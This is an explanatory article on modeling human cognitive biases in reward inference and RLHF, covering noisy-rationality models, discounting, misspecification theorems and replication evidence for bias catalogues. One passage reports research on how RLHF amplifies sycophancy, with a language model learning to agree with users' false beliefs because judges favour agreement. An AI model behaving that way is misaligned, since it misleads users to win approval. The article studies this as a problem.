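# Choosing which cognitive biases to build into models of human choice

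## How a learner models human choices, and what encoding a bias means

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person values from what that person chooses. The estimate is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. Engineers use reward inference when they cannot specify a system's goal by hand. For example, they can infer how a driver trades speed against safety from recordings of her driving, or train a language model using a large set of judgments about which of two answers is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even a press of the off switch can all be modeled as choices from a set of options, with each choice providing evidence about the reward function.

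What we can infer about people's preferences from their choices depends on how we assume preferences lead to choices. Suppose someone eats out three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A learner (the program that does the inferring) that assumes choices are roughly optimal will conclude that she prefers donuts and attribute the café visit to chance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave a case of this kind to a learner that allowed for the possibility that a nearby donut shop tempts people away from plans they would rather keep. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, which weakly supports the opposite conclusion from the same three meals. The conclusions differ only because of the human model, the assumed rule that turns a person's reward function into probabilities of her choices.

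### The noisily rational model

The standard human model is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model. People usually pick the better option, sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. For two options A and B the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Let the café be worth one unit more than the donut shop. At β = 0.5 she picks the café with probability 0.62, at β = 1 with probability 0.73 and at β = 3 with probability 0.95. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit she never errs. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(β × value).

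The program uses the formula to infer the reward function from a choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if "café better by one unit" and "donuts better by one unit" start out equally likely and β = 1, the second candidate has a probability of 0.73 after the three meals above.

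The formula is partly a convention. Jeon and colleagues derived it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best; a wider margin means a lower β. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other intuitively plausible accounts of noisy choice, such as models in which random disturbances shift the values and the person then picks the highest. Choices also depend only on β multiplied by the value difference, so doubling every value and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a learner can separate β from the scale of the values only with a calibration task, in which it already knows the reward. Many systems skip this step. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level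 on Learning Rewards*, noted that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Despite this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models on people's comparisons of answers, still uses the model's two-option formula, known there as Bradley–Terry. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed β as the usual practice and explains that it assumes people depart from their preferences through uniform random noise and not systematically.

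### Why noise and bias are different problems

A cognitive bias is a systematic, directional departure from the choices or judgments that a stated standard of rationality requires. For a learner, it matters most that the departure is directional.

A person who is indifferent between two options picks each half the time. The learner estimates the value difference as log(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the share of choices that go to the first option. With β = 1, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.2 after 100 choices and about 0.02 after 10,000. Random slips average out, so the estimate approaches the correct value of zero. But if something tilts her choices so that she picks the first option 53 times in 100, the fitted reward difference shifts by about 0.12, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculated in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that stress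 among data labelers causes such a tilt, which is untested, but the arithmetic holds for any cause. With 100 choices, a shift of 0.12 is smaller than the standard error. With 10,000, it is six standard errors, so the learner confidently infers a preference that she does not have.

Large experiments support the view that random errors do little harm when the learner models them correctly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, once with clean labels and once with random noise that reversed 33.6% of them. In both cases, performance rose with the amount of data along the same kind of curve. The curve fit the noisy results somewhat less closely, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more samples to average out. The test conditions were favorable, though, because a large reward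 model stood in for the human judges and the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the learner's model of human choice was correct.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a harmful case, in which judges tend to favour answers that agree with the user's stated belief. The analysis uses the preference probabilities of the whole population of judges, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. The learned reward still picks up the bias, because it reflects what that population prefers.

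Raising or lowering β cannot fix this in general. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and noted that such people are not noisily rational at any positive β. Fitting β to the biased behaviour often helped, but the learner often still did much worse than one that knew the true bias. Even a model that predicts behaviour perfectly may be wrong about what a person values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

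Misspecification is any difference between the assumed human model and how people actually choose, not just the biases with familiar names. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, showed that when attention varies, the standard Bradley–Terry fit can rank options misleadingly, and that comparisons alone cannot in general separate what people value from what they attended to and what they pick by default. Inattention looks like noise, but it averages out only if the learner models its form correctly.

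### Turning a finding into a formula

A learner cannot directly use a verbal finding such as "people are short-sighted". Encoding a bias means specifying which quantity in the human model changes, in what direction, and which parameter sets the size of the change.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, offer a tidy way of doing this, which they used to simulate biased people and measure what a wrong human model costs. They begin with the equation for the value of a state, known as the Bellman equation. A state is a situation in which a person has to act, such as standing at a street corner. The equation is

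V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each situation s′ that an action could lead to, the equation multiplies the value of being in s′ by a discount γ between 0 and 1 and adds the immediate reward r. It then averages these sums, weighting each by the probability P of that situation. The value of the present situation is the average for the best action, which is the action a perfectly rational person takes. To add noise, a softer operation with parameter β replaces the "max", and the person then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value), as before. Chan and colleagues produce each bias by altering only one term.

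Myopia is a discount factor γ lower than the true one. Say donuts are worth 6 and available at the next step, while the café is worth 10 and takes three steps longer. At γ = 0.9, the café's discounted value is 7.29, which is higher than the donuts' 6. At γ = 0.5, it is only 1.25, and with β = 1 the person takes the donuts more than 99 times in 100. If the learner knows β and the worth of the donuts but wrongly assumes γ = 0.9, its estimate of the café's worth will settle at about 1.7 instead of 10, however many such choices it observes.

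An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Chan and colleagues model this by multiplying each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter ω is 0 for an accurate person, positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. Suppose a café is open half the time, and is worth 1 when open and 0 when closed. A person with ω = 1 acts as though it were open with probability 0.73. A learner that assumes she knows the true odds will explain her enthusiasm by putting the value of the open café at 1.46 instead of 1.

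Modelers encode loss aversion in the reward by applying a function f to each reward r before summing. Gains become log(1 + r), and losses become −c × log(1 + |r|), where c is the extra weight on losses. If someone can take an even chance of winning or losing 10, and c = 2 (chosen for easy arithmetic), the gain counts for 2.4 and the loss for 4.8. The bet therefore has a negative value, and at β = 1 the person accepts it only 23% of the time. The weight c corresponds to the loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ, whose size is disputed. The logarithm also encodes the finding that people feel large amounts less than proportionally, so setting c to 1 does not make the modeled person rational.

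A verbal description of a bias can fit several formulas, so each formula above reflects a choice that is easy to miss. Chan and colleagues write short-sightedness in three ways: as a lower γ, as planning that stops after a fixed number of steps, and as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply with delay at first and then levels off. These formulas predict different behavior. A person with a constant γ who sets out for the café keeps going unless she learns something new on the way. Under hyperbolic discounting, she may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Evans and colleagues needed this kind of reversal to explain a walker who takes the shortest route to the café but turns off at the donut shop along the way.

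The scheme suits choices that unfold in steps and have rewards attached. It is less suited to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, which has no obvious place in the equation and needs its own formula.

### The selection problem

A bias menu is a fixed, hand-written list of biases, each with a formula. Chan and colleagues remark that people show a mix of irrationalities, "some yet to be discovered", so even a menu of every bias psychologists have catalogued would leave something out. Somebody has to decide which biases to include, and four things make that decision hard.

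For some biases, researchers have fitted an equation to data. For others, they have only described what people tended to do in an experiment. Even a fitted parameter may be unreliable. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite earlier work in which parameters from laboratory tasks often correlated only weakly with questionnaires and showed limited stability between sessions.

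People also differ in how far ahead they plan. Kim and colleagues studied this using records of 52 participants who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Of two measures based on the inferred planning depth, one correlated with self-reported anxiety and the other with motor impulsivity. A model with one "myopia" setting for everybody would describe an average person, so it would be wrong about many real people.

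The same person's planning also varies with the situation. Time pressure can make it shallower, and the prospect of a large loss can stop people from thinking a line of action through. When Kim and colleagues let planning depth vary from moment to moment, their program predicted participants' actions in unseen episodes more accurately than the standard method did, with 64.7% accuracy against 54.9% on the road-crossing task and 71.8% against 62.9% on the highway task. Some of that gain may have little to do with planning depth, because their method also blends several decision rules while the standard method uses only one. Still, it is doubtful that a parameter measured in one setting will apply in another.

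Combining biases takes a lot of computation. Evans and colleagues' program inferred five things at once: a person's preferences, her beliefs, whether and how she discounts, how strongly she discounts, and how noisily she acts. It checked every combination on a grid, in a toy world of a few streets and restaurants. Ten grid points for each of five quantities make 100,000 combinations, and each further bias with one parameter multiplies that number by ten.

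Faster computers would help with the counting but not with identifiability, which is whether any amount of the available kind of data could tell two explanations apart. The program of Evans and colleagues found that the walker who turned off at the donut shop might either misjudge her own future temptation or act very erratically. Observing more walks might distinguish these explanations. But different pairs of reward function and planning process can also produce exactly the same behaviour, and more observations of that behaviour can't tell those pairs apart. Each bias the learner considers adds more such pairs.

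## Measuring how much a bias changes the inferred reward

A bias belongs in the human model only if leaving it out would noticeably change what the learner infers. Designers can check this before they collect any data from people. They write a program that chooses as a person with the bias would, give it a reward function, and record its choices. They then run reward inference on those choices twice, once with the bias in the human model and once without it, and compare both estimates with the original reward function.

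Volunteers cannot easily replace the program because, as Chan and colleagues explain, experimenters cannot choose a person's biases and do not know her true reward function. Asking her what it is does not solve the problem, because they would need to know which biases affect her answers.

### A worked example with two prizes

Suppose someone can walk to prize A, which is one step away and worth 4, or to prize B, which is four steps away and has a value the learner does not know. She takes A. If she discounts value by a factor of γ per step, A is worth 4γ to her at the start, and B is worth γ⁴ times its full value. If she never errs, her choice implies that B's full value is less than 4/γ³.

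A learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 infers that B is worth less than 4.67. But if her true discount is 0.6, B may be worth up to 18.5. If B is actually worth 10, the learner has ruled out the correct value, and seeing her make the same choice again will not fix the error.

The learner can avoid this mistake without knowing her exact discount. Assuming 0.5 puts the ceiling on B's value at 32, and assuming 0.7 puts it at 11.7. Both allow a value of 10, as does any discount below about 0.74. However, a learner who assumes 0.5 fails to rule out values between 18.5 and 32, which her choice excludes. If she had taken B, assuming 0.5 could have been a serious error, because the learner would have concluded that B was worth more than 32 even if it was worth 20.

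Real choices are noisy, so the comparison needs a score that works with probabilities. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner finally assigns to the true reward function, averaged over many simulated cases. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Suppose B is worth either 4 or 10, with equal probability, and the person is noisily rational with β = 1 and a discount of 0.6. A learner that ignores her choice scores 0.69. The table gives the scores of learners that use one choice and know β.

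| Assumed discount | Ceiling on B if she takes A and never errs | Average log loss if she is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.67 | 1.61 |
| 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 (true) | 18.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.68 |

One noisy choice reveals little, so even a learner that assumes the correct discount does barely better than one that ignores the choice. Assuming the wrong discount worsens the inference by much more than assuming the correct one improves it. When B is worth 10, this person still takes A 75% of the time, and after seeing that choice, the learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 gives the true value a probability of only 2%.

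### Experiments with simulated people

Chan and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on eight departures from perfect rationality, each made by changing one part of the value equation. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible reward settings. With so few settings, the learner could calculate the probability of each one exactly using Bayes' rule, so any error came from the human model or a lack of data, not from approximations. The simulated people made 3, 15 or 30 moves.

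When the learner wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had kept its starting probabilities. Using the wrong model reduced performance by much more than performance varied between biases that the learner modeled correctly. The reason is the same as with the two prizes. In a small grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because the better one lay beyond her planning horizon, and the learner took this as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good.

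In many cases, the learner did much better than this if it knew the type of bias but had the wrong parameter. It could even have the type slightly wrong. Chan and colleagues simulated people who planned a fixed number of steps ahead and gave the learner a model with a low discount factor, then did the reverse. Both mismatched models beat the noisily rational one. This result is encouraging for short-sightedness, where the two formulas have similar effects, but it does not show that a rough model is good enough for every bias.

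More surprisingly, biased choices can reveal more about the reward than rational ones. For every bias except the prospect-style one, which combines loss aversion with a weaker response to large amounts, at least one parameter setting led to better inference than perfect rationality did, provided that the learner knew the bias exactly. To see why, suppose one option gives a positive reward θ and the other gives nothing. A perfectly rational person always chooses the first option, so her choices don't reveal how large θ is. A noisily rational person chooses the second option less often the larger θ is, so a learner who knows β can infer θ from how often she does so.

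Chan and colleagues compared perfect rationality with the best setting of each bias. This favors the biases, since many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The result for the prospect-style bias is no reason to leave that bias out of a human model, because how much a bias helps when modeled correctly doesn't determine how much harm it does when the learner ignores it.

They repeated the test with a simulated driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The driver placed one of four possible weights on maintaining speed and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The learner was given the driver's planning horizon.

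| Measure | Three steps ahead | Five steps ahead | Seven steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of inferred and true reward weights | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Quality of resulting driving | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

A learner that ignored the driver's behavior would have a log loss of 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged in much the same way no matter how much weight it gave to speed. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged.

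The last two rows come from a different inference method, which looks for a single best-fitting reward function. Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. In the final row, 1 is the best possible driving. The five-step horizon produced the best driving, although the three-step horizon gave more accurate weights, so a more accurate reward function does not always lead to better behavior.

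### Whether small modeling errors stay small

Every model of human choice is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this with two theorems and a series of experiments. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behavior, which is zero if the model predicts the probability of every choice correctly. If someone picks each of two options half the time and the model predicts 43% for one of them, the divergence is 0.01.

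Hong and colleagues' first theorem is pessimistic. It covers any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any human model, they can construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model's but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. They start from the model and raise the probability of actions in tiny ranges around the recorded ones. These ranges are so narrow that the person's divergence from the model stays small, but they contain all of the learner's evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since her bias would have to favor exactly the actions that were recorded.

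The second theorem gives an upper limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The averages are over possible datasets and the situations the person actually encounters. The limit holds if the behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward parameter, curves downward everywhere by at least an amount c. The likelihood then has only one peak, so a small change in the model cannot make the estimate jump to a distant peak.

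The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%. The limit can also be well above the actual error. For a noisily rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the value difference can be anything that keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99, c is 0.0099. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of up to about 1.4 in the value difference, while the actual error in the example with 43% is 0.28.

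Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount causes. The limit is proportional to the gap between the true and assumed discounts, but it grows very large as either discount approaches 1. For the two prizes, with rewards of up to 10 and discounts of 0.6 and 0.95, the limit is 700, while the actual divergence when B is worth 10 is about 2.7. The theorem supports the idea that more accurate models of human choice lead to more accurate inferred rewards, but designers still need a simulation to measure the error.

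The log-concavity condition can fail even in a simple task. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine cells in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of reward, and a slight change in the model of the human can shift the best estimate from one range to the other.

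Their simulations were more reassuring, because small divergences led to small reward errors. This held in three grid worlds, where the simulated people discounted future rewards too heavily or underestimated the chance of slipping in an unintended direction. It also held in Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft, where the simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly.

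Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Most failed to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They gave the learner a series of human models, each more likely than the last to act like this program and less likely to act like a near-optimal pilot. As the models became more like the program, the learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately.

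This is useful evidence about a bias that nobody had specified in advance. But pooling data from ten people hides the differences between them. The models also improved along a direct path from near-optimal play to the imitation. Researchers refining a human model have no such path, so they may fix one bias and leave another that had been partly canceling it out.

### When a nearly correct discount is not enough

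Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the same problem for inferring rewards from observed behavior (inverse reinforcement learning). They assumed unlimited data and asked which errors in the human model still let the learner correctly rank all possible ways of behaving. For a noisily rational person, a wrong β doesn't affect the ranking, because it only rescales the values. A wrong discount or a wrong assumption about what the person's actions lead to can change the ranking.

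The inferred reward can be very sensitive to the discount. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount of 0.95, the penalty counts for 950 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. Someone with this discount acts as though neither existed, so a learner cannot infer from her behavior whether they are part of her reward function. At a discount of 0.94, the penalty counts for only 940, and each visit has a net value of 10. An error of 0.01 in the discount therefore turns an undetectable difference into a substantial one, and larger rewards and penalties would increase it further.

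Skalse and Abate (2022) expected a nearly correct discount to give a similar ranking, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all ways of behaving identically, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount is wrong at all, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the model is wrong about what the person believes their actions do, as it would be if it ignored the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over chance events.

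They also criticized Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error as the squared distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but not which behavior is best. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative by this measure, although the best behavior under one is the worst under the other. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged that better measures exist.

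These proofs concern the worst case, so a single pair of problematic reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of candidate reward functions may remove such pairs. This explains why a rough discount was good enough for the two prizes. There, only the prizes could carry rewards, which ruled out hidden rewards for entering and leaving rooms. Chan and colleagues similarly specified in advance which three states carried rewards, and Hong and colleagues' learner had only one unknown number to estimate. A designer who wants to rely on a rough parameter therefore needs good grounds for an equally narrow set of candidates, and that set must include the true reward function.

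Skalse and Abate (2024) brought these results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They think an error-free human model will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains, so the practical question is how much error a designer has to remove. Recent work has not settled this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), part of a line of work that learns the human model from data, cites both research groups when it warns that inference can be "highly brittle", although Hong and colleagues' own experiments suggested the opposite.

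Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derived a limit on reward error for learners that must estimate hidden facts about a situation, such as a user's goals. One part of the limit shrinks as people provide more comparisons, but another part depends on how wrong the learner's model of the situation is and does not shrink. They assume that people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so their result does not cover cognitive bias, but it likewise separates error caused by too little data from error caused by a wrong model.

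### From a wrong reward to wrong behavior

The effect of a reward error also depends on how strongly a system optimizes the reward. Shapira and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for how training shifts a language model's answers toward those that score highly. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and the learned reward scores every agreeing answer 0.12 higher than every correcting one. Under the formula, weak optimization (a strength of 1) raises the rate of agreement to 53%, while a strength of 10 raises it to 77%. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, a strength of 10 would raise the rate to just over 3%.

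A test that examines only the inferred reward can therefore miss most of the harm or exaggerate it. It is better to let the system optimize each inferred reward function and then score the resulting behavior by the true reward function, as Chan and colleagues did for driving.

### What simulated people cannot settle

Simulation measures how much a bias would matter if people followed the designer's formula for it exactly. The simulated person usually has one bias at a fixed strength, but real biases may be less uniform. Horter and colleagues (2026) treat bias as depending on the particular answer a person is judging, since some people avoid an error that others make. A simulation with one setting for every judgment cannot show how well the learner would infer the reward when bias varies in this way.

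Simulation also cannot show that people have the bias. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) tested a common way of finding biases in how people learn from uncertain feedback. Researchers fit a model in which each outcome moves a person's estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward that outcome. This fraction is called the learning rate, and if it is higher for good news than for bad, they report a positivity bias. The study simulated unbiased learners that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and fitting the model to their choices still produced apparent positivity and confirmation biases. A Bayesian learner's rate falls over time because each new outcome adds less to what it has already learned. Fitting constant rates can make this decline look like a bias.

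Adding a bias that people do not have makes the human model worse, so designers should also run the test in reverse, with unbiased simulated people and a learner that assumes the bias. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.95 takes prize B because it is worth 6. A learner that assumes she is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.6, will conclude that B is worth more than 18.5.

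## Reducing a catalogue of biases to a shortlist

Whether people have a given bias at all is a question for psychology, but published catalogues of biases are poor guides to the strength of the evidence for each one.

### What the catalogues contain

The Cognitive Bias Codex, a popular graphic from 2016, lists 188 biases. A textbook by the psychologist Jonathan Baron lists 53, according to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) looked for biases that researchers had measured in individual people and found 41 in 108 studies.

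Researchers who test language models for human-like biases have made shorter lists, but mostly by drawing on the long ones. *MindScope* (2024) covers 72 biases from Wikipedia's list, among them the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue things one has put work into. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, started from the 188 entries of the Codex. They searched Google Scholar for each name together with words about management and decisions, ranked the biases by the number of hits, and kept the top 30. Three of those had no test that would work on a language model and two duplicated other entries, so the next five in the ranking took their places. The resulting dataset is usually called CogBias. (Confusingly, *CogBias* (2026) is a different benchmark, with 11 categories of bias.)

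Counting mentions measures how much people write about a bias. An article reporting that a bias failed to replicate adds to the count, just as an article confirming the bias does.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2024) introduced the BRU dataset, which has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases: anchoring, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) also tested eight biases, which they called well-established, but only anchoring is on both lists.

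The two lists overlap more than the names of their entries suggest. Knipper and colleagues' list includes representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded this field in the 1970s, proposed representativeness to explain five of BRU's eight biases. For example, people neglect base rates when they guess that a quiet, tidy man is a librarian rather than a farmer because he fits the stereotype, even though farmers greatly outnumber librarians. A designer who encoded both representativeness and base-rate neglect could correct for the same error twice. Knipper and colleagues also list prospect theory, a theory of risky choice that includes several biases.

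These datasets provide little evidence of how strong a bias is in people. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models and found each of their 30 biases in at least some of them, which is evidence about the models, not people. Horter and colleagues used both BRU and CogBias to train reward models, and by default they labeled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They chose that ratio to simulate heavily biased judges, so it is not an estimate of how often real judges err.

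### Lists built from measurements

Economists have produced a more useful list for this purpose. In *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2020) measured 17 biases in 845 American adults, twice, about three years apart. They chose biases that were prominent in behavioral economics, could be measured in a short online survey, and had a clear standard of correct behavior. The median person showed 10 of the 17.

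Even with such a standard, researchers disagree about what counts as a bias. Stango and Zinman include ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds over those with unknown odds. Berthet and de Gardelle leave it out because they regard it as a preference, although they concede that this is somewhat arbitrary. Experiments on how people choose cannot settle which classification is right, but reward inference depends on the answer. If ambiguity aversion is a preference, it belongs in the reward function, and a system acting for someone should avoid unknown odds on her behalf, whereas if it is a bias, it belongs in the human model, and the system should take the bets she would avoid.

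Stango and Zinman also tested how far the biases overlap. The average correlation between two biases was 0.13, or 0.25 between biases in the same theoretical group, such as the three kinds of overconfidence. A correlation of 0.25 means that one bias accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the published version of the study, they reduced 20 measures of biases and of attitudes to risk and time to four underlying factors, which concern beliefs, decision quality, discounting and risk. These factors describe which biases tend to occur in the same people, but they do not specify what a person high on the "discounting" factor will choose. They are therefore more useful for finding redundant entries in a catalogue than for replacing those entries.

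### Deriving many biases from a few beliefs

A theory that explained many biases at once could shorten the list more than correlations do. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, proposed that 17 biases come from six basic beliefs combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that fit existing beliefs. The six beliefs are that my experience is a reasonable reference, that I make correct assessments of the world, that I am good, that my group is a reasonable reference, that my group is good, and that people's attributes shape outcomes more than their circumstances do.

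For example, a nervous speaker tends to overestimate how nervous she looks. On this account, she starts from the belief that her own experience is a reasonable guide to other people's. She notices that she is talking fast, which fits with looking nervous, but overlooks her steady hands. She then assumes that the audience is also paying attention to how fast she is talking. The same belief could lead people to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Similarly, partisans who believe that they see the world correctly will conclude that a news report is biased if it disagrees with them. Partisans on opposite sides can reach this conclusion about the same report.

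The proposal can be tested. If it is right, biases that come from the same belief should correlate more strongly with each other than with other biases. Asking people to look for evidence against the underlying belief should also weaken every bias on the list, including those for which nobody has tried this yet.

Oeberst and Imhoff's argument warrants caution. They work it out in detail for only two of the six beliefs, which cover seven of the 17 biases. They also describe the possible routes to a belief-consistent conclusion as countless, which makes it easy to explain a known bias after the fact but hard to predict its size. Other researchers have shown that some biases can arise without any prior belief, for instance because people see more examples of one group than of another. Oeberst and Imhoff accept this, but doubt that people often start without a relevant belief.

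Simon and Read (2023) published a rival theory that covers some of the same biases. In their theory, people adjust beliefs and evidence to each other until they fit together coherently, so evidence can also change beliefs. In *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) argue that their own process is a special case of this one, and that it occurs mainly when the belief is too strong to shift. They acknowledge that the rival theory is much more formalized and list several predictions that still need testing.

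The theory's largest problem for reward inference is that it has no formula for how much less weight a person gives to evidence against her belief, which a learner would need to know. The 17 biases also mainly concern how people judge themselves, other people and groups, so they are the wrong part of the catalogue for many purposes. Oeberst and Imhoff set aside the heuristics that Tversky and Kahneman introduced, and the 17 do not include myopia, loss aversion or probability weighting, which directly affect choices with rewards attached. The theory might eventually help model judges who rate texts about politics or about people like themselves.

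Designers therefore have to examine each candidate bias individually. They can ask four questions about it and stop at the first one it clearly fails: have independent teams replicated it directly, does the effect survive correction for publication bias, does it have a formula that gives choice probabilities, and can anyone measure the formula's parameter?

### Independent direct replication

In a direct replication, researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can with new participants. If an independent team does this with a large sample and finds the effect again, the original result is unlikely to be due to chance or selective analysis.

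Three projects provide most of the large-scale evidence. Klein and colleagues (2014) ran the first Many Labs project, which tested the same 13 findings in 36 laboratory and online samples. Klein and colleagues (2018) ran Many Labs 2, which tested 28 findings, each in about half of 125 samples. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory.

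| Project | Participants | Tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 | 6,344 | 13 findings | 10 (77%) |
| Many Labs 2 | 15,305 in 36 countries and territories | 28 findings | 15 (54%) |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | 4,098 in 19 countries | 17 choice problems | 16 (94%) |

The percentages are not estimates of what share of the biases in a catalogue are real. The Many Labs teams included findings from across psychology, many of which are not biases, and the 17 choice problems all come from one theory.

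Effect size matters as much as the success rate. Researchers often report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In Many Labs 2, the median d was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. For a choice between two options, a d of 0.60 corresponds to about 63% of one group and 37% of the other picking the first option. At 0.15, the figures are about 53% and 47%.

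Gain-loss framing replicated well in Many Labs 1. Participants chose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. People chose the certain option more often when they read about lives saved. The effect size was about 0.60, roughly half the original 1.13.

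The sunk cost effect was smaller, at about 0.3. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day and rated how likely they were to go. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket gave higher ratings than those who imagined getting it free.

Money priming did not replicate in Many Labs 1. In the original study, people who saw a faint picture of banknotes behind the instructions expressed more support for the existing social system, with an effect size of 0.80. The effect size in the replication was −0.02.

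Ruggeri and colleagues' results support prospect theory's account of how people treat probabilities. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. With both probabilities divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. A person who weights outcomes by their actual probabilities cannot have both preferences, however she values money. Ruggeri and colleagues found generally the same pattern across 19 countries, but it was weaker. Many Labs 2 did not replicate a proposed extension of the theory, that people distort probabilities more when the prize is emotionally charged, such as a kiss from a film star.

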